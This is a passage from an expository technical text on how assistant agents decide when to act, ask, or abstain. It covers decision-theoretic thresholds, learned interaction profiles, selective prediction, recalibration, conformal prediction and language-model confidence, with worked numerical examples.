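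LookOut got its probability from a support vector machine, a program that learns to separate two classes of examples. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. An even split is convenient for learning to separate the classes, but it can distort the probabilities if relevant messages are rarer in the user's mail.

Suppose the classifier gives a message a probability of 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1, on the assumption that half of all messages are relevant. If only one in ten is relevant, the starting odds should have been 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the corrected odds are 3 to 9, a probability of 0.25. The uncorrected probability is close to the threshold for acting, while the corrected one is too low even to justify asking the user a question. Horvitz didn't describe such a correction, but LookOut kept collecting examples from the user's own mail and could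 retrain on them, which would bring the share of relevant messages in its training data closer to the real one.

Horvitz did not report testing whether the probabilities were calibrated, or whether users fared better with calculated thresholds than with ones they chose themselves. His data from users were about timing. LookOut recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar by hand. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a point, and LookOut used the resulting curve to delay its offers until the user had probably finished reading. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a time that depended on the probability that the user wanted help. A confidence threshold determines whether an agent speaks but not when, so an agent that relies on it alone may interrupt someone halfway through a sentence, even with a good suggestion.

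### When a question is worth its cost

The utilities for asking combine the benefit of the answer with the annoyance of the question. If Calvin's answer always lets the agent do the right thing, the outcome is worth 1 whatever he says. The values of 0.8 and 0.6 then mean that the annoyance subtracts 0.2 when he wants the action and 0.4 when he doesn't.

The value of information is how much better the expected outcome is when an agent has the user's answer than when it makes its best choice without it. The agent should ask when this value is greater than the expected loss from asking.

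| Probability that Calvin wants the action | Best choice without asking | Its expected utility | Value of the answer | Cost of the question | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Do nothing | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.36 | Do nothing |
| 0.5 | Do nothing | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | Ask |
| 0.6 | Act | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Ask |
| 0.9 | Act | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.22 | Act |

The answer is worth most, 0.41, at a probability of 0.59, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. Asking carries a penalty of 0.28, so if questions bothered Calvin by 0.13 more, asking would not be worthwhile at any probability.

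If asking is worth only 0.6 and 0.4, the threshold between doing nothing and asking (0.67) is higher than the one between asking and acting (0.5). The band for asking therefore disappears, and the agent should go straight from doing nothing to acting at 0.59. If an unwanted action is worth −2, the band returns, between 0.67 and 0.86, so questions that are too annoying for filing can still be sensible for deletion. An MIT user could have removed the band by setting the two thresholds equal, but nothing in the design would have indicated when to do so.

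Real answers are less useful than this. If Calvin ignores half the questions but all of them distract him, the value of asking halves, and with the utilities in the table, the agent should never ask. In later work, Fleming and Cohen made the decision depend on whether the user has the knowledge the system needs, is willing to provide it and would understand the request. They also proposed a qualitative version for applications without enough data to estimate these factors numerically.

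In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used the same idea to decide when a language-model agent should ask its user for clarification. They objected that confidence thresholds need tuning for each task. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four settings (the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping), by up to 1.36 utility points where questions placed a high burden on the user. This is good evidence that calculating the value of a question can replace tuning when that burden is known, but somebody still has to supply a number for how annoying a question is to a particular person.

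An agent can also spend more computation on a doubtful case before it interrupts the user. *PRISM* (2026) describes an agent that uses expected utility to decide whether to speak, and reasons at length only when a case is close to the threshold. Extra reasoning, like an answer from the user, is most useful when it could change the decision.

### A near-tie between two actions

A question is especially useful when two folders score almost the same, as with the hockey message. Fleming and Cohen's earlier objection to the MIT design was that they expected Maxims to do nothing in this case. The user would then have to notice that nothing had happened and file the message himself. Since the agent had already narrowed the choice to two folders, it could have asked him to pick one with a single click.

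The agent that Fleming and Cohen proposed in 1998 would handle a new message in five steps:

1. Check the user's rules. If one applies, follow it, and if two conflict, ask the user about the conflict.
2. Otherwise compute the action scores. The choice is clear if the best score beats the next by a set amount, such as 10%.
3. If the choice is clear, compute the MIT confidence score and use the tell-me and do-it thresholds.
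4. If it is unclear, consult other users' agents and follow their advice if it is trustworthy.
5. If the choice is still unclear, compute a "clarification factor" and ask the user if this is above a "bother" threshold.

The user sets the bother threshold. The clarification factor depends on how close the scores are, how important the candidate actions are and how often the agent has bothered the user recently. The agent judges importance from the user's do-it thresholds, so it would treat deletion as important because Calvin set that threshold at 0.95. These are rough versions of the quantities in Horvitz's rule, since a high do-it threshold suggests that a mistake would be serious, and a recent interruption makes the next one more irritating. But the clarification factor has no recognisable unit, so Calvin would need to find a good bother threshold by trial and error. Fleming and Cohen left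 the formula for the clarification factor out of their paper to save space.

The question appears in a window that shows both folders, their scores and the reason for each score. If the user picks the Hockey folder, the agent proposes two rules, one for hockey-pool messages from David Fleming and one for hockey-pool messages from anyone. The user can accept or edit either rule, or reject both.

An answer is worth more when the agent can apply it as a rule to later messages. In the earlier example, asking at a probability of 0.9 gained 0.10 and cost 0.22. If the same answer also settles the next two messages of that kind, the gain rises to 0.30 and asking is worthwhile. An agent that considers only the current message will therefore ask too rarely, particularly when it is new and most of its mail is still to come.

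If the clarification factor is below the bother threshold, the agent puts the question in a "question box" in the corner of the screen, which shows how many questions are waiting. The user opens it when convenient. This makes asking less disruptive instead of changing the threshold. Suppose that a waiting question has a utility of 0.9 when Calvin doesn't want the action, because it barely disturbs him, and 0.7 when he does, because the help arrives late. With the other utilities as before, the agent should ask when the probability that Calvin wants the action is between 0.2 and 0.75, instead of between 0.44 and 0.75. The improvement lasts only as long as Calvin opens the box, and if many questions accumulate, the box becomes a second inbox for him to manage.

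The published outline also has a gap. Suppose there are two candidate actions, all five neighbours are within the cut-off, and the neighbours on each side are equally distant. The MIT confidence is 1 minus the ratio of the lower score to the higher. If the best score is 10% higher than the other, the choice just counts as clear, but the confidence is only 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.09. With a tell-me threshold of 0.3, the agent makes no suggestion until the best score is 43% higher. Between 10% and 43%, it neither suggests nor asks, which is the silence that Fleming and Cohen wanted to end. The obvious fix is to send every prediction below the tell-me threshold to the clarification step.

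That repair would include messages for which the agent has hardly any similar cases. Asking about one of these would start a new habit, whereas asking about the hockey message would settle which of two known habits applies. *Vision* (2026) argues that an assistant should respond to the source of its uncertainty, particularly whether more interaction would remove it. In its example, a home assistant adjusts the lighting by itself where it has repeatedly seen the user's preference, and only suggests the change the first time a situation comes up. The MIT score combined both kinds of uncertainty, so it couldn't support this distinction.

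Fleming and Cohen also wanted the agent to compare its predictions with what the user did and propose when to change the thresholds, so the user wouldn't have to monitor its performance. Their paper is a design proposal and reports no user tests.

### The kind of help a user wants

Suppose a manager is scheduling a meeting for Saturday, and his agent has learned that one participant never attends on Saturdays. The agent could warn him, suggest another date or say nothing. Even if it is sure which date would suit everyone, it may still not know which of these he would prefer.

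Schiaffino and Amandi (2005), in *Personalizing user–agent interaction*, used examples like this to argue against the two-threshold method. They argued that confidence does not reflect whether the user wanted that type of help at all. They also objected that the thresholds are fixed and are the same for every action and situation.

The first objection, about the type of help, is the strongest because it would apply even to a perfectly calibrated score and separate thresholds for each action. Smith may want a warning about conflicts with his boss's meetings and a suggested date for conflicts with his own, even when the agent's confidence is the same. Some of the other objections don't fit the MIT agents, which had separate thresholds for each action. Schiaffino and Amandi also defined confidence differently, as the share of past suggestions that had succeeded, which is closer to a probability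 than the MIT score.

Schiaffino and Amandi also criticised Horvitz's approach because its utilities come from defaults, an expert or the user, and they argued that none of these sources captures how the user wants to interact in different contexts. A utility can depend on context, and Horvitz gave examples in which it did. But the values for each context are hard to find, and Schiaffino and Amandi proposed learning from the user's reactions instead.

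Schiaffino and Amandi (2004), in *User–interface agent interaction*, surveyed 42 people, some of whom had used the research group's own agents and some only the Microsoft Office assistants. On interruptions, 10% didn't mind them, 14% wouldn't tolerate them, and 76% accepted them if the matter was important and relevant. On actions without confirmation, 45% would allow them only if they knew exactly what the agent was going to do, and another 36% only if they had asked for the action. A confidence threshold meets neither condition, because a user can't tell from a setting of 0.8 which messages the agent will delete. These are opinions from a small group with unusual experience of agents, so the percentages may not hold for other users, but they make it unlikely that one policy would suit everyone.

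### Profiles learned from reactions

In *Polite Personal Agents*, Schiaffino and Amandi described the algorithm WATSON, for "Warning, Action, Suggestion, or Nothing". Each time the agent helped, WATSON recorded the situation, the kind of help, whether the agent interrupted, what the user was doing and how the user reacted. It then searched these records for rules such as "when Smith schedules a meeting in his office and the agent only notifies him of a problem, he asks it to interrupt next time".

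WATSON kept a rule if it was common and reliable enough. A rule's support is the share of all records that fit both halves of it. Its reliability, which data miners also call confidence, is the share of records fitting the first half that also fit the second. In the worked example, Schiaffino and Amandi required a support of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.8. WATSON then grouped similar rules and calculated a certainty for the preference they pointed to:

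certainty = 0.7 × S + 0.15 × E₊ − 0.15 × E₋

S is the support of the main rule, and E₊ and E₋ are the shares of the related evidence for and against it. Smith's rule had a support of 0.6 and no evidence against it, so its certainty was 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.57. This was above the required 0.2, so the preference was added to Smith's profile. From then on the agent would interrupt him in that situation. Where the profile had no entry, the agent relied on confidence instead.

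The certainty favours common situations, and it isn't a probability either. With a minimum support of 0.1, a preference that appears in fewer than a tenth of the records can't enter the profile, however consistent the user is. If the managing director moves a meeting only twice a year, the agent won't learn that Smith always wants to be interrupted when it happens.

An earlier version, WoS, chose only between a warning, a suggestion and nothing. It put a weight of 0.8 on support and required a certainty of 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, a user accepts a plain warning when a conflict involves his boss's meeting, and this preference has a support of 0.33. Even with all the evidence in favour, the preference's certainty would be 0.8 × 0.33 + 0.15 = 0.41, so WoS would discard it.

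### How the profiles compared with confidence

Schiaffino and Amandi compared WATSON with a confidence-based agent on 39 sets of calendar data. They interviewed 12 of the 42 people about their preferences and used the answers to build the sets, each with 30 to 125 interactions. The sets covered four situations: scheduling a new event, overlapping events, too little travel time between events, and a work event on a holiday. They counted a response as correct if the kind of help, or the choice between interrupting and notifying, matched the person's profile.

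On average, WATSON was correct 70% of the time and the confidence-based agent 60%. For one user scheduling new events, the figures were 50% and 37.5%. The two agents clearly differed, for example, when the user wanted only a warning about a frequent problem. The confidence-based agent had seen many such cases, so it was confident about the solution and suggested it or carried it out. When the user wanted a warning about a rare problem, the two agents behaved alike.

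The two-threshold method fails here on frequent problems, where experience should make an agent most useful. Instead, experience made the agent more intrusive than the user wanted. More data would make this worse, because the agent's confidence in the solution would keep rising.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The 39 sets came from only 12 people, so they aren't 39 independent trials. The researchers generated the interactions from stated preferences and then judged the answers against the same preferences, which favours a method designed to recover them. Real reactions would be noisier. The article doesn't give the confidence-based agent's thresholds, and higher thresholds might have made the agent less intrusive.

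The measure also treats all mistakes as equal, so a warning in place of a suggestion counts the same as an action the user never wanted. In the 2004 survey, 85% said that their tolerance depended on the type of error, and many were angriest about wrong actions. An agent that was correct 60% of the time with mild mistakes could be better to use than one that was correct 70% of the time with serious ones. We could decide between them using Horvitz's utilities, but not from the percentage of correct responses alone.

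Schiaffino and Amandi tested WoS with live feedback, which avoids the circularity of the generated data. Thirty people used a calendar agent, half with WoS and half without, and gave feedback after each response. Over 14 sessions, the agent with WoS had a higher average share of correct responses, and its performance tended to improve. But with about fifteen people in each group, differences between the users could account for part of the gap, and Schiaffino and Amandi reported neither the spread within the groups nor a statistical test.

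### The burden of learning preferences

To learn that a user dislikes a kind of help, an agent generally has to offer it. Smith kept receiving notifications he didn't want until he had objected often enough for the agent to form a rule. With three kinds of help and two ways of delivering each, the agent has six combinations to learn about for every type of problem. Thirty interactions provide an average of five examples of each. If Smith's wishes also depend on whether the meeting belongs to him, his boss or an employee, the number of combinations rises to eighteen, and the same thirty interactions provide fewer than two examples of each on average.

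A mail program receives thirty messages in a day. At two a week, thirty calendar conflicts take fifteen weeks, and by then Smith's preferences or job may have changed.

Users also get tired of teaching the agent. In Schiaffino and Amandi's survey, 59% of respondents were willing to give explicit feedback at first but not after using the agent for some time, and 90% were more forgiving of mistakes at the start than later. Both findings are reasons to do most of the learning early. But the researchers recognised that without later feedback, an agent may miss changes in the user's interests.

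Asking people their preferences in advance would avoid some of the trial and error, but 40% of those surveyed couldn't name a situation where they clearly preferred one kind of help to another. Most of them had limited experience with agents. Users like this can hardly fill in a table of utilities either, and might do better with cautious defaults that ask before acting. For an experienced user with a few firm preferences, such as never being interrupted during a meeting, stating them once is quicker and more reliable than waiting for an algorithm to learn them.

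## How selective prediction sets a threshold

In selective prediction, a model answers on some inputs and abstains on the rest. The idea dates from the 1950s, when C. K. Chow studied machines for recognising characters. A user of the MIT agents could look for a workable threshold in a record of the agent's past predictions. Researchers in selective prediction, by contrast, study what error rate a threshold will produce on future cases and how much evidence they need to keep that rate below a limit.

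### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the most likely answer has probability p, giving that answer costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the system should abstain when

p < 1 − c

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rule, which is to act only when confidence is above 1 − c, where c is how bad it is to abstain relative to making an error. If Calvin thinks filing a message himself is a tenth as bad as finding it in the wrong folder, c is 0.1 and the agent should act only when its confidence is above 0.9. Horvitz's formula gives the same threshold when, compared with not acting, a wrong action loses 1 − c and a right one gains c.

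Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system abstains at each threshold. Suppose an operator lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.89. The system now answers the cases whose top probability lies between those values, and gets between 10% and 11% of them wrong. Adding up the errors in every such slice, from 1 down to the threshold, gives the total error rate. The operator can count the cases in each slice without knowing the right answers, and so could calculate the error rate from mail that nobody has sorted yet.

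A single threshold gives the best trade-off only if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that when they contain errors, separate thresholds for each class do better. The MIT agents' separate thresholds for each action could have helped in the same way. If an agent is overconfident about deletions in particular, a higher do-it threshold for deletion corrects for it.

The penalty for abstaining, c, depends on who takes over. Calvin's own choice of folder is right more or less by definition, so c is just his effort. A doctor who takes over from a program can be wrong too. Suppose the program has an 80% chance of reading one scan correctly and doctors have a 70% chance. On a second scan, the program's chance is 95% and the doctors' is 99%. With a threshold of 0.9, the program hands over the first scan, although it is more likely than the doctors to be right, and keeps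 the second, although it is less likely to be right. In learning to defer, the system also learns from the person's past decisions where that person is likely to do better, and hands over those cases. This requires records of how both people and the program did on similar cases, which a mail agent would hardly ever need to collect.

### The risk–coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases in which the system doesn't abstain, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Each threshold produces one pair of values, and the risk–coverage curve plots them all. The hundred invented predictions from the calibration check, with twenty at each of five confidence values, give this curve:

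| Threshold just below | Predictions accepted | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 40 | 6 | 40% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 12 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 30 | 100% | 30% |

The tell-me and do-it thresholds are two points on the curve. With a do-it threshold of 0.8, the agent acts on 20 messages and gets 2 wrong. With a tell-me threshold of 0.4, it acts or makes a suggestion on 60 messages and gets 12 wrong, so the selective risk at that point is 20%. Among the 40 suggestions alone, 10 are wrong. This error rate is higher, at 25%, because the agent acts on its most confident predictions instead of suggesting them.

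Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with a perfect ranking, which accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. With this ranking, an agent that is right on 70 of 100 messages would make no mistakes until its coverage passed 70%. The agent in the table has a selective risk of 20% at 60% coverage, so its score could be much better. Some of the gap will always remain, because no score can identify the exceptions a user makes on a whim.

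Discrimination determines the shape of the curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores for ranking the same predictions, made by one image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One score was the network's highest output. The other measured how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second.

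Calibration doesn't change the curve, but it lets a user find a point on it without looking at outcomes. If the agent reported each group's accuracy as its confidence, the expected error rate above any threshold would be the average of 1 − confidence over the accepted predictions. For the top two groups that is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 15%, which is correct. The original values of 0.7 and 0.9 give 20%, and for all hundred predictions the original values give 50% when the real error rate is 30%. Calvin would be too cautious with this agent, whereas he would delegate too much to an overconfident one.

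### Recalibration

Recalibration turns a score into a probability using a record of past scores and outcomes. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve,

P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × s + B))

where s is the score, and A and B are chosen to fit the record. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps that can rise with the score but never fall. If predictions at 0.3 were right 60% of the time and an equal number at 0.5 were right only 50% of the time, it would give both groups 55%. Platt scaling has only two numbers to fit and so needs less data, but it does badly if the real relationship isn't S-shaped.

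Neither method changes the order of the predictions, apart from creating ties, so neither improves the risk–coverage curve. Rabanser and Papernot tested a related method, temperature scaling, on three image classifiers. It consistently improved calibration but left the gap to a perfect ranking largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it reordered the predictions.

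Recalibration would have let MIT users read the confidence score as a probability, at least while their habits stayed the same. But it could not have distinguished between predictions that the formula had scored the same. Fitting a probability to the margin and the support as separate inputs could have distinguished between them.

### A limit on the error rate

Chow's rule requires a penalty for abstaining, which Geifman and El-Yaniv argued is often hard to state, giving the example of an autopilot that disengages and alerts the driver. In their method, the user states the highest acceptable error rate and how sure to be of staying below it. The program then picks a threshold using held-out data, which are labelled cases not used to train the model. The method needs a score that ranks predictions well, but the score doesn't have to be a probability.

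The error rate observed on held-out data isn't enough by itself, because a short run of successes can be luck. If n automated actions were all right, the highest error rate b that is still consistent with them at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05

After 20 actions without a mistake, b, the upper bound on the error rate, is 14%. Showing that the error rate is 5% or less takes 59 actions without a mistake, or 93 with one mistake. With a fifth of Calvin's mail above his do-it threshold, the agent needs about nine days to take 59 actions.

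These figures assume that he fixed the threshold in advance. If he picks it by looking at the same predictions, he may choose one that did well only by chance, as Kozierok and Maes may have done when they drew thresholds on Agent 1's graph. Geifman and El-Yaniv's program sorts the held-out cases by confidence and finds the threshold by repeated halving. It divides the permitted 5% chance of failure among the thresholds it tries, to account for having tried more than one.

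With 100 cases, the search takes seven steps, each with a permitted chance of about 0.7% of wrongly accepting a threshold. An error limit of 5% then requires 97 predictions above the threshold without a mistake, so the search is useful only for a nearly perfect agent. With 5,000 cases, the search takes thirteen steps, and 109 predictions above the threshold without a mistake are enough.

Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 5,000 held-out images to set a threshold for a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They asked for an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence. With the resulting threshold, the classifier labelled 79% of separate test images (its coverage) and got 0.92% of those wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, coverage was only 21% with an error limit of 2%.

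According to *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026), practitioners often skip the correction, pick a threshold whose observed error rate is below the limit, and report that the system is risk-controlled. But even if the true error rate is exactly at the limit, the observed rate will still fall below it about half the time.

An overly cautious bound is also a problem, because it requires more data than necessary. *CASEL* (2026), which deals with agents that use software tools, limits the harm from directly executed actions with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that is easy to calculate. For a threshold fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality needs 600 actions without a mistake to establish a limit of 5%, while the exact calculation needs 59. The exact calculation is the better choice when the only data come from one person's mailbox.

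Even a correct limit applies only to the average over everything above the threshold. As with calibration, results on personal mail can be poor even when the average is good. Setting a separate limit for each kind of message would require 59 actions of that kind.

### Other scores built from distances

The MIT margin compares two distances, one to the closest case that has the predicted action and one to the closest case that has any other action. Later researchers arrived at similar ratios. *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposes a "trust score" that can check any classifier's predictions against its training examples. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) inverts the same ratio to measure how unusual a case looks. The software library prosemble has a version for classifiers that compare each case with typical examples of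 every class.

Suppose the closest case with the predicted action is at distance 1 and the closest with another action is at distance 4. With one neighbour on each side, the four scores are:

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MIT margin | 1 − d_pred/d_other | 0.75 |
| Trust score | d_other/d_pred | 4 |
| Conformal nearest-neighbour measure | d_pred/d_other | 0.25 |
| prosemble confidence | (d_other − d_pred)/(d_other + d_pred) | 0.6 |

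Given the same distances, all four measures rank predictions in the same order, provided the conformal measure is sorted from low to high. They therefore have the same risk–coverage curve, but a threshold of 0.7 would mean something different on each.

The full MIT score also counts the neighbours on each side and lowers the confidence when few of them are close. The trust score does neither, but it can first discard the most isolated examples of each class, which helps with accidents. If Calvin accidentally deletes a message at distance 0.5 from the new one, the trust score falls from 4 to 0.5, but it returns to 4 if the method discards that deletion as an outlier. However, the method may also discard examples of a rare habit, such as what Calvin does with a quarterly report, because they look like outliers too.

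A milder remedy is to sum several distances on each side. *CPSC* (2021) describes a conformal measure that does this. If the three closest filed messages are all at distance 1 and the three closest deleted ones are all at distance 4, the ratio is 3/12 = 0.25. The accidental deletion, at distance 0.5, raises this ratio to 3/8.5 = 0.35, but it raises the ratio of the single closest distances from 0.25 to 2.

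Jiang and colleagues tested how well the trust score identified right and wrong predictions. On five small standard datasets, with three types of classifier, it consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence. On larger image datasets it did little or no better, and they called the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. The advantage also shrank as the classifier became more accurate.

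This modestly supports the MIT group's use of relative distance, since a mail agent has a few features rather than thousands of pixels. But Jiang and colleagues didn't test the MIT score. Their trust score checks a classifier that works differently, while the MIT agent used the same neighbours to make the prediction and to judge it. The tests also compared only rankings, not calibration.

### How conformal prediction uses the ratio

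Conformal prediction compares a new case's ratio with the ratios of past cases. It returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. For Calvin's mail, with an allowed error rate of 5%, it would work like this:

1. Assume provisionally that one action, such as filing, is right for the new message.
2. For this message and every remembered one, divide the distance to the closest other message with the same action by the distance to the closest with a different action.
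3. Find the share of all these ratios, including the new message's own, that are at least as large as the new message's. This share is the p-value.
4. Keep the action in the set if the p-value is above 0.05.
5. Repeat for every other action.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the messages is equally likely. If filing is the right action, the new message's ratio is then equally likely to have any rank among the ratios. It falls in the top 5%, where the method drops the right action, at most 5% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the ratio is a poor measure of similarity, although the sets may then be too large to be useful.

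Suppose the agent remembers 99 messages, and the new one has a ratio of 0.25 if Calvin files it and 4 if he deletes it. For simplicity, assume that the provisional action doesn't affect the other ratios. If 30 remembered messages have ratios of at least 0.25 and 3 have ratios of at least 4, the p-values are 31/100 = 0.31 for filing and 4/100 = 0.04 for deleting. The set contains only filing. For a less consistent user, 12 remembered messages might have ratios of at least 4. The p-value for deleting would then be 13/100 = 0.13, and the set would contain both actions. The MIT formula did not account for how consistent a user was.

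The method also keeps the agent from ruling out actions based on too few cases. With n remembered cases, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), so the agent can't exclude any action at the 5% level until it has 19 cases. By contrast, the MIT agent could reach a confidence of 1 after five deletions.

Shafer and Vovk also report a "credibility", the allowed error rate at which the set becomes empty. Low credibility means the case looks unusual whatever the answer, while a set with two actions means the evidence conflicts. An agent could stay silent about the unusual message and ask Calvin to choose when the set has two actions. The MIT score did not distinguish these cases.

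### Why a 95% set isn't a do-it threshold

The 95% doesn't apply specifically to the sets with only one action left, which are the obvious ones for an agent to act on. Shafer and Vovk drew 1,000 random samples of 25 iris flowers, and each time predicted the species of one flower from the length of its sepal, a leaf-like part under the petals. With an allowed error rate of 8%, the nearest-neighbour sets contained the right species 96% of the time. But 795 of the 1,000 sets contained both species, so they couldn't be wrong. Of the 196 sets that contained a single species, only 84% were right, so an agent that acted on those would be wrong twice as often as the 8% suggests.

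Researchers have since extended conformal methods beyond prediction sets to control other kinds of error. Conformal risk control keeps the expected value of a loss below a limit, provided that a stricter threshold can never increase the loss. The share of all mail that the agent mishandles meets this condition, but selective risk can rise as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if the agent's most confident prediction is wrong, a threshold that leaves only that prediction gives an error rate of 100%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) and *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extend the approach to selective risk.

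The effect of an error limit depends on whether it applies to all messages or only to those the agent acts on. An agent that acts on 20% of messages and gets 10% of those wrong mishandles 2% of all mail, and so does one that acts on 4% and gets half of those wrong. A user would probably accept the first agent but uninstall the second.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out another weakness of limiting the expected error. A single deployment can exceed the limit if results vary widely. With an expected error rate of 5%, half of all users could see no mistakes while the other half see a 10% error rate, and Calvin, who has only one agent, could be in the second group.

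*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone. The user sets an "autonomy budget", which limits the rate of harmful actions among those the agent carries out. The budget is a do-it threshold in units that a user can understand.

### Three folder buttons

An assistant can also offer several actions without any guarantee. *MailCat* (Segal and Kephart, 1999) describes a mail assistant from IBM that put three buttons above each message, one for each of the folders it ranked most likely. It learned from the mail already in the user's folders, so it could make useful predictions on the first day.

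In simulations on six people's mailboxes, the top prediction was right 60% to 81% of the time, and the three buttons included the right folder 80% to 98% of the time. Segal and Kephart could offer three folders because they had decided against filing messages automatically, which would have required the agent to choose one.

Unlike MailCat, which showed a fixed number of buttons whatever the success rate, a conformal set varies the number of actions to meet a target success rate. If the target were 90%, Kephart would often need more than three buttons, because three were right only 80% of the time. The user with the best results would need fewer than three on average, since two were right 94% of the time.

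MailCat's choice seems better for a row of buttons. If the right folder is missing, the user only has to file the message by hand as usual, and buttons that stay in the same place are easier to use than a list that keeps changing length. The guarantee matters more when the agent acts by itself, but then a set isn't enough and the agent needs a limit on selective risk.

### When the user's habits change

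Exchangeability fails once Calvin starts deleting the bpm posts he used to file, because the deletions all come after the filings and so not every order is equally likely. The first post after the change is close to dozens of filed posts and far from any deleted one. The conformal set will therefore contain only filing, and the MIT agent would also wrongly predict filing with high confidence.

Shafer and Vovk show a milder case with 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The last 2,007 differ systematically from the rest. With an allowed error rate of 5%, the nearest-neighbour sets were wrong 5% of the time on the earlier images and 8% on the later ones. When the researchers shuffled all the images, the error rate was 5% throughout.

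Larger changes in the data can distort the ranking of predictions by confidence as well as the confidence scores themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers on increasingly distorted images. On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy. This improvement shrank to nothing as the distortion grew, and abstaining made the most overconfident models less accurate. Recalibration cannot fix this, because the wrong predictions are no longer ranked lowest. Rabanser and Papernot found the same tendency with distorted photographs and with tissue images from a different hospital.

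A score that ranks answers well on new data may still need a new threshold. *SIEVES* (2026) therefore includes a stricter test, in which a threshold chosen on one set of answers to questions about images stays fixed for five other datasets. The results support reusing the score in many settings, but *SIEVES* concludes that they don't show that the error rate is controlled on unfamiliar data.

Much recent work tries to restore a guarantee, and how well this works depends on the type of change. If Calvin starts to receive more personal mail, his old decisions are still good evidence, but too few of them concern personal mail. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows how to correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common, if the proportions of each kind are known.

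The correction reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 10 of 100 recorded messages are personal, and personal mail now makes up half of what Calvin receives. Each personal message then gets a weight of 5 and each of the others about 0.56. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 100 messages are equivalent to only about 36 equally weighted ones. The correction also doesn't help with the bpm posts, where the messages are the same but Calvin's response has changed.

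Another approach is to adjust the threshold after every outcome. For a target error rate of 5%, the agent could raise the threshold by 19 small steps after each mistake and lower it by one step after each success. These steps balance only if one action in twenty is wrong, so the error rate should settle near 5% over a long period, whatever the user does. But the mistakes may all come in the week after a change in the user's behavior. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) compares thirteen methods for data that changes over time, and reports that methods of this type control the long-run average error but guarantee nothing about any particular period. Methods with a fixed calibration set either lose their guarantee on such data or abstain. The paper's own method runs a separate statistical test for each possible threshold, and aims for a limit on selective risk that holds at every moment.

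These methods also require feedback on which actions were wrong. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) presents a method that works with less feedback, since the system learns only whether its answer was right, not what the right answer would have been. Calvin's agent often gets even less, because it can't tell whether his silence means approval.

A better calculation can't remove the problem entirely. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) reviews results showing that a guarantee under arbitrary change requires either assumptions about the change or a willingness to abstain. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) examines whether the score behind the threshold measures the right kind of uncertainty. For the bpm posts it doesn't, because a score built from distances to past cases can show that those cases conflict or are far away, but not whether Calvin still likes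 the music.

The remaining option is to check the agent's recent work. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a random sample of cases from a recent window to calculate an upper limit on selective risk in that window. Calvin could do the same with a random sample of the automated actions from the past two weeks, of which there would be about 92 at his rate. To be 95% sure that no more than 5% were wrong, he would have to review 41, almost half of the work he delegated, and find no mistakes. A service with thousands of users could spread such checks across all of them only if their habits changed in the same way.

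## Confidence and abstention in language models and agents

A language model can suggest a folder for Calvin's mail without a record of how he handled earlier messages. Given a message and a list of his folders, it names one, and if he asks for its confidence, it gives a percentage. The MIT agent calculated its confidence from distances to past cases. A language model doesn't have these distances, but developers can instead estimate its confidence from the probabilities of the words in its answer, the percentage it gives, the agreement among repeated answers, or the output of a separate program that they train to predict whether the answer is right.

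### The probability of the words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each token that could come next. Suppose the model gives the two tokens in a folder's name probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. Their geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, can serve as a confidence score. Unlike their product, 0.36, it doesn't shrink just because an answer is long.

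This score measures how likely the model is to write those words at that point. If the model could equally well write "Hockey" or "the Hockey folder", the probability is split between them, so each wording scores lower even if the folder is certainly right.

Token probabilities can be well calibrated in a model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict a large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that pretraining penalises a model for giving the actual text a low probability. If the model gave its likelier responses too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to correct the error. OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses.

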